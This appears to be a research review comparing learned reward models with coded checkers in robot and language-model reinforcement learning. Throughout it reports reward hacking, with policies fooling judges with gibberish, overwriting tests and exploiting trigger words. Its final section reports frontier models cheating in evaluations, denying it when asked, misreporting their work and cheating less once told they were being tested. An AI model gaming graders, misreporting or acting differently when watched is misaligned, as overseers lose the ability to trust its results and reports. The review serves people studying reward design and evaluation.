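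In simulation, where both kinds of reward are available, visual rewards can come close to coded ones. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight tasks, policies trained with a visual reward did about as well as policies trained with hand-written rewards computed from the simulator's internal state. However, methods of this kind often add the visual score to the simulator's own reward of 1 for success, so a program may still define when the task is done.

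In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a simulator's labels from video alone. On three tasks, policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal. Policies trained on predicted yes-or-no labels did significantly worse, even though the true signal was also yes or no. A coarse reward that works well when a program computes it exactly may work badly when a network predicts it.

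### One policy, two rewards

These comparisons measure how often policies succeed, but not what they do when they fail. The main experiment in *CriticHack* measures both. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A trial succeeds if the arm opens the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. It counts as a wrong-drawer failure if it does not succeed and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

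The researchers started from a policy trained on demonstrations, which succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. They trained copies of it with the same optimizer for 5,040 episodes each, changing only the reward. Some copies received Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight video frames. Others received a completion signal, calculated as the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. A third group received scores from RoboReward-8B, the larger of two reward models that Lee and colleagues trained.

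| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. The rise of 1.6 points under the completion signal is too small to distinguish from zero.

The completion signal was computed from the simulator's exact state, so it didn't depend on identifying from an image which drawer had moved. It also measured the same quantity that the researchers used to define success. This makes it a good control for testing Robometer, but it also makes coded rewards look better than they usually are, because most of them match the designer's goal less closely. Even this signal was incomplete, because it had no term for the upper drawer. The share of all episodes, including successes,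 in which the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further rose by 5.0 points under the completion signal and by 15.7 under Robometer.

The wrong behavior grew gradually under Robometer. In a second study, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after each successive quarter of training. Success also rose throughout, so by that measure the policy was not overoptimized.

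With a more restricted policy, the learned reward did cause a catastrophic failure. The researchers froze the network that generates the arm's movements and trained the policy only to choose which of 24 fixed sets of random numbers the network starts from. In two runs, each tested on 64 episodes, training on Robometer reduced successes from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Training the same choice on the simulator's signal raised successes to 54 and 58.

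The first study's policies behaved similarly on a physical robot arm. The researchers ran 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 with each group of trained policies, without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the completion policies in 10.0%. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%. The 95% interval for the 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the Robometer and completion policies is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero.

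### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, a developer might check whether the reward model gives successes higher scores than failures. A standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's 512 episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But it was only 0.539 when the failures were wrong-drawer openings, and 0.914 for the other failures, in which the arm mostly made little progress. Since 17% of the failures were wrong-drawer openings, the overall figure is

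$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The easy cases hid the failure that training went on to increase.

The success rate also passed, because wrong-drawer openings mainly replaced attempts that would have failed anyway. Training with a KL penalty weights each execution by an exponential of its reward. When optimization is weak, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the executions it can replace. On the drawer task, an outcome can replace any execution. The table shows the results for a penalty weight β of 1, assuming every episode scores exactly the average for its outcome.

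| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 18% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 58% |

For this to happen, Robometer only had to score opening the wrong drawer well above a typical failed attempt, even if it scored opening the correct drawer higher.

The researchers also ran the calculation with the actual episode scores, choosing β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The calculation can only reweight what the starting policy already does, whereas training can also create new behavior.

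### Predicting the failure before training

Developers can use the same rule to test a proposed reward before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcome of each execution and score each execution with the proposed reward. They then compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the executions those failures would replace. In *CriticHack*, this test took between 120 and 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

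The researchers tried the test on the stacking task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on the block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the prediction depended on whether correct or wrong stacks scored higher. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was.

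| Arrangement | Average score, correct stack | Average score, wrong stack | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy in second position | 0.55 | 0.67 | 20% → 69% |
| Decoy in first position | 0.73 | 0.52 | 18% → 0% |

In the second arrangement, success also rose to 88%. In a third arrangement, the decoy was in the second position but was sometimes blue and sometimes nearly red. The researchers correctly predicted that wrong stacks would not increase in this case. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements.

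Swapping two similar cubes reversed the behavior that the learned reward produced. The common view is that programs, not neural networks, change their behavior this much after a small change in the scene.

The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of them before training. But someone has to think of a failure before they can label it. A developer who never considered the upper drawer would have grouped those episodes with the other failures and found nothing wrong. Tests of hand-written reward code have the same limit. The labels also take no extra work only in simulation; on a physical robot, a person would have to watch the videos.

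### Repairing the learned reward

Rewording the instruction did not fix Robometer. When the researchers changed it to "open the top drawer", episodes in which the middle drawer opened still scored higher (0.75) than episodes in which the top drawer opened (0.60). When they changed it to "pick up the cup", the scores dropped almost to zero. Robometer evidently responded to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction named.

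The repair in *CriticHack* removes the misleading evidence instead. After each episode, the software edits the simulator's record of the scene to put every object that the instruction does not name back where it started. It then renders the video frames again, and Robometer scores the new frames. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the arm gets little credit. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27.

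Training on the new frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had produced wrong stacks, these no longer occurred, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Training still increased wrong-object failures when the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, so re-rendering alone did not explain the improvement.

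This repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so someone training directly on a physical robot cannot use it in this form. The repair gives a learned reward some of the access to state that makes the coded reward reliable.

A simpler repair made the policy worse. It kept Robometer's score only if no unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, and otherwise set the reward to zero. This coded rule also had perfect access to state, but it ignored the fact that opening one drawer usually nudges the others. Of the starting policy's 88 successes in 512 episodes, 85 broke the rule. Because of these false negatives, training on this reward reduced the number of successes to 25.

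Camera-based rewards can avoid Robometer's mistake. The researchers also trained a small classifier to judge success from features of the policy's camera images, using 384 episodes labeled from the simulator's state. Some of those episodes came from policies already trained against learned rewards. The classifier gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all episodes. In the second drawer study, using it as the reward raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 13.3 for a completion signal and 8.4 for Robometer, without a detectable change in wrong-drawer failures. A learned reward can therefore match a coded one on this task if its training data include relevant failures, although here a program supplied the labels.

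### Visual rewards on real robots

Failures are scarce in most robot data because researchers mainly record successful demonstrations for policies to copy. Lee and colleagues created artificial failures by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot had not carried out, and by cutting videos short. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot episodes, each with a human-checked progress score from 1 to 5. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points. Without the artificial failures, a smaller version's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

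Average errors hide large differences between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error averaged 0.811 but ranged from 0.283 on one group of recordings to 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B's error reached 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. A reward model that works in one laboratory may therefore be much less accurate in another.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies directly on a real robot arm, using a person or one of two models to judge each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

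| Judge | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The arm clearly learned something useful from RoboReward. On the monkey task, RoboReward led to 10 successes against the person's 15, a gap that could be chance. The more accurate of the two models also trained the better policies, and Lee and colleagues found the same relationship in simulation. The drawer experiment in *CriticHack* fits that relationship less well, because RoboReward raised both success and wrong-drawer failures there. Success rates alone would not reveal such a side effect on the real arm.

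Visual rewards also fail to penalize damage and sloppy work. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, gave three reward models a video in which a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. When another robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, the rewards from two of the models kept rising. The models' rankings of pairs of real-robot attempts matched people's rankings 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. The learned models miss the collision because their training data contain too few examples of such violations, whereas a hand-written reward that measured only the lid's position would miss it because the author left out the condition.

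Liang, Lin and colleagues found that general-purpose vision-language models detected lost progress fairly well after a robot dropped something. When a robot put an object in the wrong place, their detection rate was barely above their false-alarm rate. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress until someone checks it against the instruction.

The wording of the instruction can also change the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,390 real-robot recordings with 21,673 paraphrased instructions and asked models for progress scores from 1 to 5. It counted a contradiction when the same recording received a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. For example, one recording scored 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

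When the paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory outputs on 60.7% of recordings. RoboReward 8B did so on 11.4%, and on 3.4% when only individual words changed. Larger general-purpose models were not reliably more consistent. Jeung and colleagues filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. In a check of 210 candidates, the filter caught 24 of the 25 that people had flagged.

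They had 11 models choose the best of 20 recordings, but did not train policies. Models that gave inconsistent judgments more often tended to choose worse recordings. If a training run uses one wording throughout, the policy may get a good or bad reward depending on the phrase the developer happened to type. A program that measures how far a drawer has opened avoids this problem because it doesn't process the instruction, but somebody has to write or generate a program for each new task.

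### Coded rewards without a simulator's state

None of these experiments tests a coded reward under comparable conditions. In the hardware trials of *CriticHack*, the policies ran on a real arm, but the completion signal had been used earlier, during training in simulation. The coded rewards for Ma and colleagues' four-legged robot were also used during training in simulation. A robot does not need its reward after training, so a coded reward can use the exact state available in the simulator. The remaining risk is that the simulator differs from the real world.

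Training on the robot itself removes this advantage. Lee and colleagues call hand-crafted rewards for real robots brittle and describe long periods of tuning by trial and error. But they also say that the robots they cite as having learned to walk and handle objects in the real world all relied on hand-crafted rewards or human judgments. Their own experiment has no programmed reward, so it doesn't measure how brittle one would be. Nodari and Cerutti measured how faulty labels affect agents that follow coded rules, but only in simple games.

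The harm a measurement error does depends on the kind of error. Small errors in the measured opening matter only near the 54 mm threshold, as with the 3 cm rule for lifting a brick, and they don't reward the policy for opening another drawer.

Confusing the two drawers is more dangerous. Suppose a program pays 1 for opening the middle drawer, but the camera system it relies on mixes up the two drawers in a share q of episodes, chosen at random. A wrong-drawer opening then earns q on average and a correct one earns 1 − q. With the starting policy from the first drawer study, and no reward for other failures, the average reward over all episodes is

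$$0.172\,(1 - q) + 0.141\,q$$

By the rule from *CriticHack*, weak optimization makes wrong-drawer openings more common if q exceeds this average, which happens when q is above about 17%. If q were 10%, they would become less common.

Robometer gave opening the wrong drawer about 95% as much reward as opening the correct one. The camera system would have to confuse the drawers in almost half of all episodes to do the same. A permanent fault could be worse. If someone swapped the two drawers' tracking markers, the program would give no reward for opening the correct drawer and full reward for opening the wrong one. Replacing the exact drawer position in the *CriticHack* experiment with an estimate from the robot's cameras would show how often real tracking errors are of this kind.

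## Rule-based checkers and model judges compared in language-model training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check exactly, such as math problems with known answers. The model samples several answers to each question, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The checker may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on tests, or it may be a second language model acting as a judge.

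The training algorithm then compares the answers within each group. In the usual method, group relative policy optimization, answer i has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r stands for the rewards of the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For a group of eight, the advantages are:

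| Accepted answers | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

When training compares eight answers to the same question, it reinforces an accepted answer most strongly if the other seven are rejected. If a question is too hard for the model and the checker accepts one wrong answer, training therefore strongly reinforces that wrong answer. If the checker accepts all eight, the model learns nothing from them, whether or not they are correct.

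DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularized reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2025. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, that R1's developers preferred rules to neural reward models because rules are harder to exploit. Rules also take little compute to run and need no human ratings. Some researchers made stronger claims; Cui and colleagues, for example, called exact matching unhackable.

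### Rules that reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based checkers with model judges, first on fixed answers and then in training. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four math datasets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's labels closely matched those of two people. The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers of one strong model.

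Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it was about 99% or higher on all four datasets. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. It was lower, especially on a fifth dataset of general science questions:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
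| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues highlight an average recall of 86%, but that figure is for the Verl checker, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers can interpret mathematical notation and average 92% and 93% recall on the math datasets. A checker may still reject "45°" because the answer key has π/4.

For every 700 correct answers, a checker with 86% recall and 99% precision rejects 98 and also accepts about 6 wrong answers. Nearly all its errors are therefore false negatives, which a policy cannot exploit for reward. But recall fell as the models generating the answers became stronger, because they solved harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match. Optimization can therefore cause a shift that makes a coded objective less accurate even if the policy never exploits it.

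A model judge can recover some of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker that applies rules first and then uses a small language model to review only the answers the rules reject. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. A policy trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six math tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with rules alone. The judge increased training time by about a quarter.

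### A better judge that trained a worse policy

The small judge in the hybrid had not been trained specifically to judge answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on about 20,000 examples of good judgments. The copy's recall on correct answers that the rules had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. They then used the fine-tuned copy to train a new policy.

For about 450 steps, the reward from this hybrid stayed close to the reward GPT-4o gave the same policy. Then the training reward rose sharply, GPT-4o's reward eventually fell steeply, and the policy's test scores collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single meaningless symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, which the hybrid's judge marked as correct.

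The diagnosis doesn't depend only on GPT-4o, which is itself a learned judge, because the test scores fell too. The same thing happened on two other datasets, at around step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on general science. The table gives test scores for policies trained on each dataset. The math scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the later decline.

| Checker used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
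|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules, then Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

General-verifier is also a fine-tuned language model, and it did better than rules on all three datasets, so fine-tuning doesn't always ruin a judge. Someone choosing between the two fine-tuned judges by accuracy would have correctly picked General-verifier, but would also have preferred the exploited judge to the model it was fine-tuned from.

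To look for weaknesses, Huang and colleagues gave the judges 13 types of worthless answer to 471 problems. Some judges accepted one type as often as 78% of the time. Fine-tuning had raised the rate at which their own judge accepted near-empty answers from 23.6% to 29.5%, but lowered the rate for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. Before fine-tuning, the judge was thus about as easy to fool overall, yet the policy trained against that version never exploited it. They suspect that this policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness and, if so, a stronger one might.

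xVerify, a type of judge that outputs only a verdict, resisted worthless answers. Most of the other judges write out some reasoning first. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted about 1% or less of the main types of worthless answer. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy's score on a competition math test was at its highest at the end. They suggest that a worthless answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, and that training a judge only to separate right from wrong teaches it to ignore irrelevant text. Both explanations are untested.

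Stronger model judges can also be more accurate than rule-based checkers when answers are hard to compare. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are matrices, equations or piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, and people found that o3 was right in 94% of them. A sample of disagreements can't show errors that both made. But when the researchers trained policies on such problems with a large model as the judge, scores rose by 7 to 18 points, and they also rose on ordinary numerical questions.

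### A logic checker that accepted lists

Models can also exploit programs, even those that apply their rule without error. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separates them, such as that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The checker applied the proposed rule to the trains in the problem and accepted it if it labeled them all correctly. A list of the eastbound trains also passes this check, although it would be useless for a new train.

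Renaming the trains and cars before checking fixed the problem, because a real rule still works under new names but a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only which check supplied the reward, and scored both copies with both checks.

For the copy trained on the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original check's score kept rising while the other leveled off, and the gap grew steadily to about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. For the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

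The policy therefore found the loophole fairly suddenly but exploited it more and more over the next 250 steps, and its true performance stalled instead of collapsing. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge produced the more abrupt and damaging failure. The common view predicts the opposite, but the two experiments used different tasks and models, and Helff and colleagues trained only one copy of their model with each check.

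The shortcut also appeared in released models. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-mini used it 0 times with little reasoning, 32 times with a medium amount and 84 times with a lot. The smaller GPT-5-nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. Models trained without RLVR never used it. Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters never used it either, but a version with more RLVR training used it 13 times.

### Random errors and J

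If a checker's errors are random, a single number largely determines their effect. Let ρ₊ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and ρ₋ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then has an average reward of ρ₊, and a correct one has 1 − ρ₋. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

Comparing answers within a group cancels whatever reward they all share, so J measures how strongly training favors correct answers.

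Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues measured both error rates on 500 math problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers, was 0.896. A model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Its average reward was therefore 0.838 for a correct answer and 0.336 for a wrong one, and J was 0.502.

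In theory, a policy learns more slowly as J, the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, falls toward 0. It learns nothing at 0 and learns to give wrong answers below 0. Experiments partly support this. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2, a Qwen model still scored 72.0% on math problems, compared with 75.9% when trained without reward errors. With half the rewards reversed, J is 0 and the model failed to learn. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, at J = 0.4. Two checkers with the same J can also have different effects. In coding experiments by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

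J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is most misleading when the policy can change the error rates. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase and makes no other mistakes. If 2% of wrong answers contain the phrase when training starts, J is 0.98. If the policy learns to put the phrase in every answer, the checker accepts every wrong answer and J falls to 0.

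### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such errors by adding mistakes to an exact checker. With each faulty checker, they trained two models for 500 steps to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The table shows how often a single sampled answer was correct after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo3, 7 billion |
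|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a stock polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

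The random errors and the format rule mainly delayed learning. When the checker accepted near misses or the polite word, the policy improved but plateaued well below what it could do. The programming term led both models to collapse. All of these checkers are short programs, and the polite-word and programming-term versions differ by one word.

The difference lies in what else the models do when they use the word. Those that learned the polite word put it at the start and then solved the problem much as before. Those that learned the programming term began writing code they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t,

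$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

where S is the set of answers containing the trigger and A* is each answer's advantage under the exact checker. Take a group of eight answers, four of them correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three answers contain the trigger and two of those are correct, C is +0.33. If only one is correct, C is −0.33.

They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

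| Conditional advantage | Share of answers with the phrase at the start | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that tend to accompany correct answers spread along with them, and the true reward then levels off. A phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers can die out if it is rare, because the policy stops using it as it becomes more accurate. If the phrase is common enough, training reinforces it before the policy becomes accurate enough to drop it. Two phrases of this kind had almost the same conditional advantage but ended at opposite extremes, and one was about twice as common as the other at the start.

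The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome of training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the policies ended up worse. They think this rule taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A checker that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate of almost 100%, but it only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive text that caused the language detector to make errors.

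The trigger's reliability also matters. When the programming term was accepted only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At that rate, a policy that always uses the term and never solves the problem earns a reward of 0.8, slightly less than the 0.86 that an accurate Qwen can earn. When the term was accepted 50% of the time, the policies didn't exploit it.

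The results were similar with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming term during training, so the error that had ruined the other models didn't affect it. Accepting near misses, which had caused only a plateau before, made this model collapse at most of the tolerances. Whether a coded objective ruins a model can therefore depend on the starting policy.

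When an exact checker was used on one training step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required the checker on every other step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### What 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi find throughout their synthesis that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and repeat it. For example, Li, Wu and Liu trained ten policies against one model judge, and five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took over within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge to reject known exploits prevented such collapses, but a new search still found text that fooled it up to 31% of the time.

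Errors that a policy cannot exploit can still slow learning so much that training ends before the policy catches up. Under a KL penalty, longer training may not close the gap. In one set of experiments, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude that rule-based checkers can err in either direction. Programs that match final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while programs that test only part of what the designer wants, like the train checker, accept outputs they should reject. Model judges usually accept too much as well, but one reward model rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

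Small details of a program can also change which answers it accepts. Xin's audit of math checkers found one that accepts answers off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. Four configurations in the audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in other ways.

The evidence is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, the policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Qwen models can also respond unusually to training. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a math test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen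 model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

### Unit tests as rewards

For programming tasks, the checker usually runs the model's code on unit tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output. Tests can cover only some inputs, so a program may pass every test and still be wrong. When Liu and colleagues expanded the tests in a popular benchmark 80-fold, the largest drop in pass rates was 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

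Incomplete tests don't always damage training. In an experiment by Zhang, gaps in the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. Some wrong programs passed, but their share didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy didn't learn to seek out the gaps. A deliberate search is much better at finding them. Rajan's automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

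Tests that a language model adds to catch wrong solutions can end up rejecting correct ones. When Rajan had a model write tests to close gaps in test coverage, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the known correct solution. A policy trained on the defective tests would get no reward for solving the problem correctly.

Rewards for speed are harder still to specify. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips. A correct program scored

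$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

where the two T's are the running times of a reference program and the new one. An incorrect program scored 0. An honest program that takes twice as long as the reference therefore scores 0.8, while a copy of the reference scores 1.3. The models did learn to copy it, and Baronio and colleagues added strict rules to detect this and other tricks.

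When the policy received partial credit for code that merely compiled, it produced code that compiled but didn't work, much as Popov and colleagues' robot arm collected a bonus for grasping without stacking. One smaller model exploited the reward and failed to learn the task. A stronger starting model trained with the stricter checks went from solving 56% of new tasks to 82%, and its programs became about twice as fast.

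Wu and Tang observed a similar effect when a policy could overwrite its own tests. The policy first tried to overwrite them, failed and stopped trying. It later tried again and succeeded, most readily when it earned little reward from honest solutions. One model eventually cheated on 99.9% of its answers and solved 1.2% of the problems.

Models do not always learn to exploit their rewards. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models learned to game coding rewards very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through reinforcement learning alone.

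Proof software such as Lean is an unusually reliable checker of mathematical proofs. It verifies every logical step, but not whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. An audit of five sets of formal problems found some statements that were trivially true, which any policy could prove, and others that were impossible to prove.

### Testing a checker before training

A developer can look for a checker's false positives before training a policy against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes fuzzing, an old method of testing software with large numbers of odd inputs. The fuzzer starts with a task and its correct answer, generates flawed answers of known types, and runs them through both the checker and a stricter version of it. Any wrong answer that the checker accepts but the stricter version rejects points to a specific bug.

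Ray wrote deliberately flawed checkers for three kinds of task and then fixed them one step at a time:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before fixes | The most useful fixes | After all fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | Require a clearly marked final answer | 0% |
| Commands to other software | 87% | Check the values, not just the field names | 0% |
| Programming | 56% | Ignore printed text and add hidden tests | 0% |

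The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because Ray chose the bugs, the fixes and the test cases. In a separate set of 16 wrong and 4 correct programs, a checker that relied on visible tests and printed output accepted all 20. The version with hidden tests accepted only the 4 correct ones.

Ray then tried an existing open-source math checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers Ray had labeled wrong. All ten mentioned the right value in a sentence but not as a final answer, so another designer might accept them. A stricter checker rejected all 60, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for the first. Fixing false positives can create false negatives, so developers need to measure both.

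A simple search using only the rewards found an exploit in the arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all of them. The search chose from a fixed list of answer templates, and Ray didn't train a language model, so a model in training might take much longer. Like other tests of reward code, fuzzing misses any exploit that nobody thought of, such as listing the trains.

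### How often current models game their graders

Evaluators also measure how often trained models exploit a grader during a test. These rates reflect a model's whole training, so evaluators can't use them to separate the effects of rule-based checkers from those of model judges. The rates indicate how readily current models look for exploitable errors.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that the institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

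*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by peralice (2026), an evaluator at Goodhart Labs, reports how often two current Anthropic models cheated on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with planted loopholes. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. Most of Fable's cheating was in two of the environments. At first peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged some of it, but then found that Fable had misreported the numbers used in its own code.

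In one environment, peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results tentative because the work took only a couple of days. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on an obvious test may not carry over to situations the model doesn't recognize as tests.

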